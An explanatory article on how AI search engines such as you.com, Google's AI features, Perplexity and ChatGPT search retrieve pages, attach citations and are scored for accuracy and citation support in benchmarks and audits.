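# Accuracy and citation correctness in AI search engines: you.com, Google and their competitors compared

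## How an AI search engine produces an answer with sources

An AI search engine answers a question in prose and links to the web pages it cites as its sources. An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. In an AI search engine, a language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more, does part of that reading and writes the answer. This saves the user time, but the user sees less of the evidence, and the answer may not match the pages it links to.

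The Californian company you.com opened its search engine in 2021. In December 2022 it added YouChat, a chatbot that answered with live web results and citations, and its main product is now a chat assistant. Google has three products. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, which Google launched in May 2024 with a post on its blog, Elizabeth Reid's *Generative AI in Search* (2024). AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search for longer questions and follow-ups. The Gemini app is Google's general-purpose chatbot, which can also search the web. Perplexity, from the start-up of the same name, answers questions with cited web sources. ChatGPT search is the web search built into OpenAI's chatbot. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant, the successor to Bing Chat.

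None of these companies publishes a full account of its system, so outsiders infer the process from help pages, developer manuals and patents, or they guess. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and the now defunct NeevaAI for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They could say only that they expected each engine to give a language model the question together with retrieved content. Documents published since then confirm this general design.

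### From the question to the page

An AI search engine often first determines whether to search. ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The version of Gemini that Google offers to developers also starts by determining whether a search could improve the answer. If the model does not search, it answers from what it retained in training and has no retrieved page to cite.

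If an AI search engine does run a search, it usually rewrites the user's question first. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, a narrower one about a single drug, "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT added the year itself, which was sensible at the time, but a wrong year would steer every later step towards outdated pages. The user's location and saved preferences can also shape the query.

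Google uses the term "query fan-out" for sending out several related searches at once. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, Google says these searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

The engine then retrieves and ranks pages. Google's AI features use the company's ordinary ranking systems, to different degrees, to find pages in its index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports remarks by Google's Nikola Todorovic, who described AI Overviews as a normal search with a few extra queries and a summary on top, and AI Mode as a bigger, separate platform that also uses search. ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search providers.

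A Google patent from 2023, *Generative summaries for search results*, lists signals that could decide which pages reach the model. Some depend on the question, such as a page's rank for that query. Others belong to the page itself, among them its popularity, its freshness and a measure of trustworthiness based on its author, its domain or the links pointing to it. The number of pages can be very small; the patent mentions taking the top two or three. (A patent sets out what a company might build, and the running product may differ.)

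A whole page is often too long to use, so the system extracts passages. The system in the patent can pick a snippet that shares words with the query or is close to it in meaning, and a second model can condense the text if it is still too long. This step can drop a qualification that appears two paragraphs further down the page without anyone noticing. ChatGPT's underlying models can partly remedy this because they can search, open a page and find a term within it as separate actions, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

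### Writing from the passages

The language model now writes an answer using the retrieved passages. Engineers call this grounding, which means making a model write from retrieved text rather than from what it learned in training. In practice, the model still draws on its training. The Google patent allows for summaries that contain material "not directly (or even indirectly) derivable" from the retrieved pages, which the model supplies from its "world knowledge". The patent presents this as a benefit, and it may well make answers more fluent and complete. But it also makes citations harder to check, because readers can't tell from the wording whether a sentence came from a retrieved page or from training.

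Chance also affects the answer and its sources, because a model picks its words partly at random and retrieval can return different candidates each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same 200 consumer questions on each of three topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources changed from run to run, although the pages themselves stayed largely the same. In one sample of running-gear questions on SearchGPT, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of citations and Runner's World 6.0%, a difference that Sielinski found could be due to random variation. One user may therefore see an error that another user asking the same question does not.

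### Two ways of attaching a citation

A citation can enter the answer while the model is writing or after it has finished.

OpenAI's guide to citation formatting describes the first method. The developer gives a short identifier to each document, block of text or range of lines in the source material. OpenAI recommends blocks as the default because they are more precise than documents and easier for the model than lines. The model writes a marker containing the identifier after each sentence that the source supports. Ordinary software then looks up the identifiers and turns the markers into links. The instructions tell the model not to invent identifiers, and software can reject any that no search returned, but it can't as easily check whether the model chose the right one.

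The second method adds links after the summary is written. In the Google patent, the system takes a portion of the summary, such as a sentence, and picks a candidate page. It converts the sentence and the page's text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold, the system treats the page as verifying the sentence and adds a link, which can lead to the matching passage. Otherwise, it can try another page before moving to the next sentence.

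This procedure has two weak points. First, a passage can closely resemble a claim without supporting it, as with "the bridge opened in 1889" and "the bridge opened in 1898". Second, the model may not have used the candidate page to write the claim. Under the patent, the system can run a new search on the finished sentence, and the model can even write the summary without any retrieved pages. A link found this way may support the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for whether the model used the cited page to write the claim.

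*C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on citation methods, describes systems that add citations after the answer is written by tracing a sentence back through signals inside the model, rather than by matching text to text. This requires a second round of computing. Citing while writing takes a single pass but depends on the model handling the marker format correctly.

Some suppliers can add citations either while the model writes or after the answer is complete. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, calls these options "fast" and "accurate" citations and lets its customers choose between them. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the fast mode is slightly less precise.

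*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite while writing the answer with four that add citations afterwards, using four sets of test questions. On a set of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for the correctness of its citations but produced only 27% of the citations it should have. Citing afterwards scored 75% and 74% on the same measures. When two specialists from a university library checked samples by hand, the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of the others. Cohere considers citations added afterwards more precise, but in this fact-checking test they were less precise than those produced during writing. The two findings come from different systems, and Saxena and colleagues ran nearly all their methods on one small open model, so neither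 establishes which approach works better in a commercial engine.

Their finding about retrieval is more likely to carry over. When the model cited as it wrote, giving it retrieved text raised citation correctness from 27% to 77% on the fact-checking set. That difference was larger than the one between the two ways of citing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches using outside evidence retrieve it before the model writes and 18% afterwards.

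A reader usually cannot tell which method produced a link. In an example from Google's developer documentation, an answer about the Euro 2024 football final comes with a note that links characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page and characters 57 to 124 to a UEFA page. Either method could produce such a note. The links also do not show everything the system retrieved. OpenAI tells developers that the pages consulted often outnumber the pages cited.

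### Whether to show the answer

The last step is to decide whether to show the answer. Withholding an answer because the evidence is too weak is called abstention. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the 1,450 questions that Liu and colleagues put to it, while Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat each declined fewer than 0.5%. Abstaining was easier for NeevaAI because its answers sat on a page of ordinary search results, which remained useful without them, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer leaves its user with nothing. Google's AI Overviews also sit on a page of search results, and they often do not appear, because Google shows them only when its systems judge them "additive to classic Search" (*AI features and your website*).

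### One answer with four kinds of sentence

Suppose someone asks about the lighthouse at Marrow Head. The place, the pages and the answer are all invented.

| Sentence in the answer | What the reader finds behind the link | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse at Marrow Head first shone in 1871. | The harbour authority's history page, which gives 1871 | Yes | Yes |
| The tower is 31 metres tall. | The same page, which gives no height | Yes | No |
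| The lamp switched from oil to electricity in 1934. | A travel blog that gives 1934; the real year was 1943 | No | Yes |
| Visitors can climb the tower every day in summer. | An error message; the tower closed to visitors in 2019 | No | No |

Every step worked for the first sentence. The problem with the height began in the writing step, when the model supplied a figure from its training because no retrieved passage mentioned one. The figure happened to be right, but the citation step compounded the problem by attaching a page that was on the right subject and did not contain the height. The same process could have produced a wrong height with a link that looked just as credible.

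The system got the date of the electric lamp wrong at the retrieval step, when it ranked a carelessly written blog above better pages. The model reported the blog accurately and linked to the right passage, so checking the answer more strictly against the cited page would not have caught the mistake.

The last sentence failed at two steps. The model had found nothing about visits but wrote something plausible, then made up a web address resembling the harbour authority's other addresses. A system that accepts only identifiers from its own searches would have blocked the link, though not the sentence. A link can also be dead because the system used a stored copy of a page that has since been removed. OpenAI, for example, lets developers restrict its search tool to stored copies. In that case the claim may have had real support that the reader can no longer see.

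Someone checking the answer against the facts would pass the first two sentences, while someone checking only whether the linked pages support the claims would pass the first and third. Both would score the answer at 50% but disagree about half of its sentences. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that "verifiability is not factuality". They used two measures, both of which test support rather than truth: citation recall, the share of statements needing evidence that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

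The word "hallucination" obscures this distinction because it has several meanings. Google's developer documentation uses it for factual errors, which grounding is supposed to reduce. By that definition, the answer about Marrow Head contains two hallucinations, the date of the electric lamp and the summer visits. Some researchers, particularly those who test how well models summarise a given text, apply the word to any claim that the text does not support, even a true one. They would also count two, the height and the visits. Saxena and colleagues use the narrower term "citation hallucination" for a citation that a model has made up or that points outside the collection of real sources. Only the dead link fits that definition.

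## Correct answers: what accuracy tests measure

Accuracy is the share of answers that agree with the facts, whether or not their citations support them. The 1934 date for the lamp at Marrow Head was therefore an error, even though the linked travel blog supported it. Auditors have reported accuracy of 85% and 91% for Google's AI Overviews, but these figures do not measure how often the linked pages support the text.

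A tester compares an answer with an answer key, and the score depends on who wrote the key, how they chose the questions and what they counted as an error. An audit of four chatbots by the evaluation company Forum AI shows how much the definition of an error matters. Experts judged 12,542 responses, and an answer about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Material flaws include partisan lean and links to foreign state-controlled outlets. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

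Even the 36% figure is a strict count, because an answer counted as wrong if it contained a single false statement. By contrast, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which many companies use to compare models, scores only one fact per answer.

### One question, one fact

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on (KVOS-TV). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A human trainer wrote a question and its answer, with a link as evidence. The question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, so "where did they meet" had to become "in which city did they meet". The trainer then looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second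 trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two disagreed.

Some faulty questions remained in the test. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the test's questions, chosen at random, the researchers found problems with the data in 2.8% of them. For instance, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. An engine can therefore lose about three points because of faulty questions, and a gap of a point or two between engines near the top of the scale means little.

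A language model uses the question and an answer key to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the whole key and nothing that contradicts it. For example, the key to the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup is Wout Weghorst. An answer that gives his name and the minutes of his goals counts as correct, but the grader can't check the minutes against the key, which contains only his name. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, despite the hedge.

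Wei and colleagues chose this narrow target because a long answer can contain dozens of claims that are each hard to check. With one agreed fact per question, grading is quick and reliable. They read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with the grader on two. But the score covers very little of what a user reads. If the question had been when the lighthouse at Marrow Head was first lit, the four-sentence answer would have earned full marks despite its two false sentences. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

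*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a smaller, cleaner version of SimpleQA. It uses 1,000 of the original questions, some of them modified, addresses wrong answers in the key, and improves the instructions to the grading model. It still measures the same thing, scoring one fact per question, and is designed to test what models remember from training when they work without any tools.

An engine that can search the web has the different and usually easier task of finding a page that contains the answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the original 4,326 questions, so a high score with search mainly shows that an engine can find and read the right Wikipedia article. OpenAI has also published the questions with their answers, so an engine might find the answers there.

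People ask search engines vague questions, questions with several good answers and questions whose answers changed recently, but SimpleQA excludes all of these by design. Its questions are also harder than a random sample would be, because at least one model had to get each one wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes a little closer to ordinary searches, with a set that starts from questions that many users have shown an interest in. But it keeps only those that were difficult for models, so a score on that set doesn't estimate the share of everyday questions an engine gets right either.

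### What a wrong answer should cost

With a "not attempted" grade, testers must decide how to score an engine that declines to answer. Suppose one engine answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 85 right, while a more cautious engine answers 80, gets 76 right and declines the other 20.

| Way of scoring | Answers all 100 | Answers 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 85% | 76% |
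| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 85% | 95% |
| F-score, which combines the two shares | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| 1 point if correct, minus 1 if wrong | 70 | 72 |
| 1 point if correct, minus 3 if wrong | 40 | 64 |
| 1 point if correct, minus 9 if wrong | −50 | 40 |

To see why the order flips, assume that the two engines did equally well on the 80 questions they both answered. The first engine then got 9 right and 11 wrong on the 20 that the second declined. Those 20 answers add 9 points to its score if there is no penalty for errors, but they lower its score if the penalty is more than nine elevenths of a point per error.

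The F-score, which Wei and colleagues report for SimpleQA, combines the first two rows but still favours guessing. It is their harmonic mean, 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*), where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the cautious engine that threshold is about 42%, and the other engine's guesses were right 45% of the time.

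A fixed penalty removes this loophole. If a wrong answer loses *p* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Choosing the penalty requires a judgement about the user's needs. Someone settling a pub argument might accept a penalty of 1, but someone checking a medicine dose should want a far higher one.

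The choice of scoring rule changed how two models ranked in 2024. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o had a slightly higher F-score, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude would have ranked higher, with −7.2 against GPT-4o's −22.6.

Adam Kalai, the OpenAI researcher who pointed out the F-score's flaw to Wei and colleagues, makes a broader argument with his colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which defines hallucinations as plausible false statements. Most of the tests companies use to compare their models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing never lowers a score under that rule, so a company that trains and selects models for high scores will end up with models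 that guess. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can decide whether it is sure enough to answer.

The argument about incentives is strong, but the remedy also requires models that can estimate how likely they are to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that the models consistently overstated it. A model told to answer only when it is 90% confident would still answer many questions on which its chance of being right was much lower.

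Tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, give some evidence of what happens when chatbots stop declining news questions. NewsGuard asks chatbots about false stories in circulation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most of them declined many such questions in 2024, but a year later they answered every one. The share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Part of that rise is automatic, since a refusal can't contain a false claim. The chatbots had also begun to search the web, which exposed them to whatever was online, so guessing alone can't explain the change.

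A test can also leave out the questions an engine declines to answer. Google shows no AI Overview on many searches, and an auditor who counts only the overviews that appear is using the second row of the table, where declining doesn't lower the score.

### News from the same day

Questions about same-day news are a purer test of an engine's search than questions about older facts, such as who won an award in 2010, which a model can answer from its training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used same-day news to test six chatbots with web search switched on, from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top stories from six regional services of BBC News, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and a language model turned each service's stories into 25 questions. Each question had five options and asked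 about a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 responses.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Responses with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | 97.8% |
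| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These are high scores for news a few hours old. In 2022 the best systems scored roughly 60% on a comparable test of recent news. How often a chatbot linked to a source (last column) shows no clear relation to its accuracy. GPT-5 linked to a source almost every time and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro linked least often and came third. But six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

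The multiple-choice format raises every chatbot's score. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without, although the chatbots ranked in the same order. Guessing explains only part of the difference, because a chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed among five options for the rest would score about 77%. The options probably also help it work out what to look for. People typing a question supply no options, so 71% is the better guide to ordinary use. Even that may be too high, because the test questions were precisely worded and stated the date.

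The exact order at the top is also somewhat uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first by less than a point, wrote the questions. The BBC also restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, and a chatbot that can't read the original article has to find the same detail elsewhere. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and GPT-5 in 0.2%. This difference may have lowered GPT-5's score, but Claude never cited the BBC and still got 90.4% right.

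Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language, but accuracy in Hindi was still lower when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. They attribute most of the gap to search. The chatbots understood the Hindi questions but often retrieved English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

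This audit counts an answer as correct if it matches the BBC story of the day. A matching answer is usually true when the question is about a score or a death toll, but it may not be when the question is about a loosely defined statistic. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English shipping site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The audit counts this as wrong, although the answer agreed with a published source and may rest on a different way of counting sailors.

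Mistakes of this kind, in which the chatbot found a related page with different details, made up 32.7% of the 1,497 errors. In another 38.8%, the search found nothing sufficiently relevant. The chatbot misread the right page in only 3.3%. In a further 9.2%, it found the right information but formatted its reply in a way the scoring program could not read, so a user would not have noticed an error. These shares are rough because the three language models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on just over half of them, but the gap between search failures and misreadings is too large to be explained by that disagreement.

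### Questions with a mistake in them

People misremember names and mix up events, then repeat the mistake in their questions. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues took the English-language questions from four days and changed one detail in each, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. They gave the altered questions to four of the chatbots, which had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered ones. According to the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok 4 answered 70% of the altered questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%.

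Flagging a false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details, so in at least a quarter of all cases it flagged the error and still gave a wrong final answer. Grok flagged only 59% but came first, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. The chatbot that accepted false details most often did so 64% of the time.

In these results, a small mistake in a user's question can matter more than the choice between the leading engines, an effect that could not have been found with the 2,100 accurate questions alone. The results do not predict how often users get wrong answers, because every question in this part of the test contained a planted error and most real questions presumably do not.

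The same thing happens with everyday questions. The British consumer organisation Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, although the actual allowance was £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. Which? itself says the tools were already useful for basic research but made too many errors for comfort.

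Some false premises are spread deliberately. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them. One question was neutral ("did this happen?"), and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Ukraine that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

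NPR gave an answer the top grade only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed completely in 12 of 180 responses, never challenging the story. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not warn that no government had confirmed the story until the sixth paragraph.

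Ordinary search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), compared with just under 7% for the chatbots. NPR passed a page of results if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even if few readers would have clicked on it. However, one of the four search engines was the Russian company Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate for stories that Russia was spreading. The comparison suggests that chatbots were at least as safe a starting point as search results, but it doesn't give a failure rate for Google's links alone.

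The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. They corrected the false stories more often than not, but they failed completely more often than the links below them. Results varied widely by company. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually corrected the story. Microsoft's summaries on Bing appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually didn't correct it. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. There were only 62 summaries in all, so Bing's results heavily affect the average, which would mislead someone who uses only Google.

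Google objected that such questions are rare and that many answers marked as failures still offered useful context and links. The first point is fair, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary searches. But rare questions can matter a great deal when a false story is spreading. The test may even have been easy in one respect, because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers usually haven't addressed a story in its first hours.

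This test did not include you.com. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including you.com's Smart Assistant, on ten false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots together repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That figure combines results from chatbots as different as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how often you.com repeated the claims.

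### Asking again the next day

All of these tests score an engine on one answer to each question, although the same engine can give a different answer on another day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact therefore asks leading AI models the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria, two of which depend on time. An answer is consistent if it stays materially the same from day to day and under different wordings, and timely if it reflects current information. These two criteria can conflict. If a government changes a benefit rate, for example, an engine that keeps giving the old rate is consistent, but its answer is wrong.

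Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested chatbots on 22 questions over ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and staff graded the responses by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer at all. They had more trouble with outdated information, which they presented as current, and with rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several gave one country's rule as if it applied to the whole United Kingdom.

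Twenty-two questions about British public life are too few to estimate an engine's accuracy on other subjects. But repeating them daily can show whether an engine keeps making the same mistakes, which even a much larger test can't show if it asks each question once. If two engines both score 90%, one might always get the same tenth of the questions wrong, while the other gets each question wrong one day in ten. A user who asks again will often expose the second engine's mistakes, but never the first's.

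Asking again has some value as a check, even with a single model. When Wei and colleagues put each SimpleQA question to the same model 100 times, the answers it gave most consistently were the most likely to be right. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by reviewing the evidence and sources, and that the second response is usually better. Neither method helps when the engine keeps finding a page that is wrong, such as the travel blog that gives 1934 for the lamp at Marrow Head.

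## How citation support is defined and scored

A tester checks a citation by opening the linked page and seeing whether it supports the sentence. This requires no answer key, so it also works for long answers and for questions with no single agreed answer. Many later tests adapt the definitions that Liu and colleagues published with their 2023 audit.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence of an answer as one statement. A statement is fully supported if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "according to the cited pages" in front of it. Recall is the share of statements needing evidence that are fully supported, and precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

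Take a second invented answer about the lighthouse at Marrow Head, with five statements and six citations.

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse first shone in 1871. | Page A gives 1871 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its tower is granite and has been white since 1902. | Page A mentions the granite, page B the white paint and its date | Yes, by both pages together | 2 of 2 |
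| The lamp switched to electricity in 1934. | Page C gives 1934, which is wrong | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The tower is 31 metres tall. | No citation | No | None |
| Visitors can climb it free of charge every day in summer. | Page D says entry is free but gives no opening days; page E is about parking | No | 0 of 2 |

Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67), or 63%.

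An engine can score well on either recall or precision alone while citing its sources badly. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, it would have high recall but very low precision. An engine that wrote ten sentences and put one correct citation after one of them would have 100% precision but 10% recall. Its F1 would be only 18%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

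### The 2023 audit of four engines

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat between late February and late March 2023. Their 1,450 questions came from 12 sets, including real Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, and new posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sent each Reddit question to the engines within five minutes of its posting, before any search engine could index the replies.

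The 34 paid raters had to pass a qualification test. They first judged how fluent and useful an answer was without seeing its citations, then picked out the statements that needed evidence and opened the cited pages. In a sample of 250 answers, each rated by three people, pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a statement had full support.

| Engine (early 2023) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
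|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.50 |

YouChat pulled the average recall down to 51.5%; the other three engines averaged 65%. YouChat left most of its statements without adequate citations, though nearly two-thirds of the citations it did give were good. The products have changed a great deal since these results were collected, so the table doesn't show how well you.com or Perplexity performs now.

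Scores also depended heavily on the questions. Average recall was 66% for Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, but 44% for the Oxford essay questions. YouChat's recall ranged from 3% to 32% across the 12 question sets.

The engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to cite less well. YouChat ranked first for usefulness and last for both recall and precision, while Bing Chat had the best precision and the lowest usefulness. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, and −0.53 between recall and usefulness. Both correlations follow from the four engines' averages in the table, so they rest on four data points and don't show that the more useful answers from any one engine are worse cited.

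Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its cited pages, and a page nearly always supports text copied from it. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Its citations scored well even though the answer missed the question. YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph with no citations. The researchers see no reason an engine couldn't be both useful and well cited.

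### Hard cases

Partially supported sentences get no credit in citation recall. If the cited page supports nine of the ten facts in a sentence, that sentence scores the same as one the model made up.

Precision is scored a little more leniently. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone, so pages A and B both counted for the granite tower and its white paint. But if page A had also covered the paint, the citation to page B would have been an error, even though page B would still help a reader confirm half the sentence.

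Even statements of common knowledge need a citation. The instructions to raters include "The sky is blue" among the sentences that need one, along with a count of the breaths LeBron James took in February 2023, which no source is likely to contain. Only sentences that make no claim about the world are exempt, such as questions to the user or a chatbot's remarks about itself. Because the rule covers every claim, raters don't have to guess what is obvious to readers, which can vary. But engines also lose points for leaving out citations that few users would miss.

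An answer can also include unnecessary citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which told the user nothing new, and none to its actual answer, "three months". A test that scored each cited phrase separately could still give this response a high precision score.

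A paraphrase that drops a qualification is harder to classify. For example, a page may report that a drug shortened colds in one small trial of adults, while the answer says that the drug shortens colds. The 2023 instructions leave such cases to the rater's judgement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describes a test with an explicit category for overstated claims. In a sample of 102 claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that a human rater had accepted, apparently because it applied that category more strictly. Someone reading about medicines would probably want the stricter standard.

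The definitions work least well when pages disagree. Raters in the 2023 audit could record that a page both supported and refuted a statement, or that two cited pages contradicted each other, but the formulas for recall and precision don't account for these conflicts. The formulas also ignore pages the engine did not cite, so an answer that cited the travel blog for 1934 would get full marks even if five better pages gave 1943.

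### From human raters to automatic judges

Liu and colleagues' raters needed about four minutes per answer, or more than 350 hours for the whole audit. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared statements with pages about 80,000 times, which was feasible only because a language model did the comparing.

An automatic check usually starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims, each asserting a single fact. This solves the problem of partial support, but it also changes the score. The five statements about Marrow Head become seven claims, because the granite and the paint are checked separately, as are free entry and daily opening. The cited pages support five of the seven, so the same answer scores 71% instead of 60%.

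Splitting can also remove the context a claim needs. One answer in the 2023 instructions says that 32 characters travel to Canterbury in Chaucer's tales and continues, "This includes the narrator, the host, and the Canon's yeoman". Nobody could check the second sentence without the first. The program that does the splitting has to restore the missing context, and can introduce mistakes when it does.

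The tester must also decide which claims a citation covers. Liu and colleagues (2023) counted only the citations within a sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, since writers often use one reference for several sentences. Such uncited sentences lower recall under the 2023 rule, but under the newer rule they are checked against the cited page and may be found unsupported.

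Next, a program downloads the cited page and compares it with the claim. Many researchers have used entailment models, which are classifiers trained to decide whether one text implies another. Newer audits mostly use an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to decide whether the page's text supports the claim. Neither can judge a page that the program failed to download. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of links they could not read, while Onweller and colleagues counted such links as failures on a separate measure.

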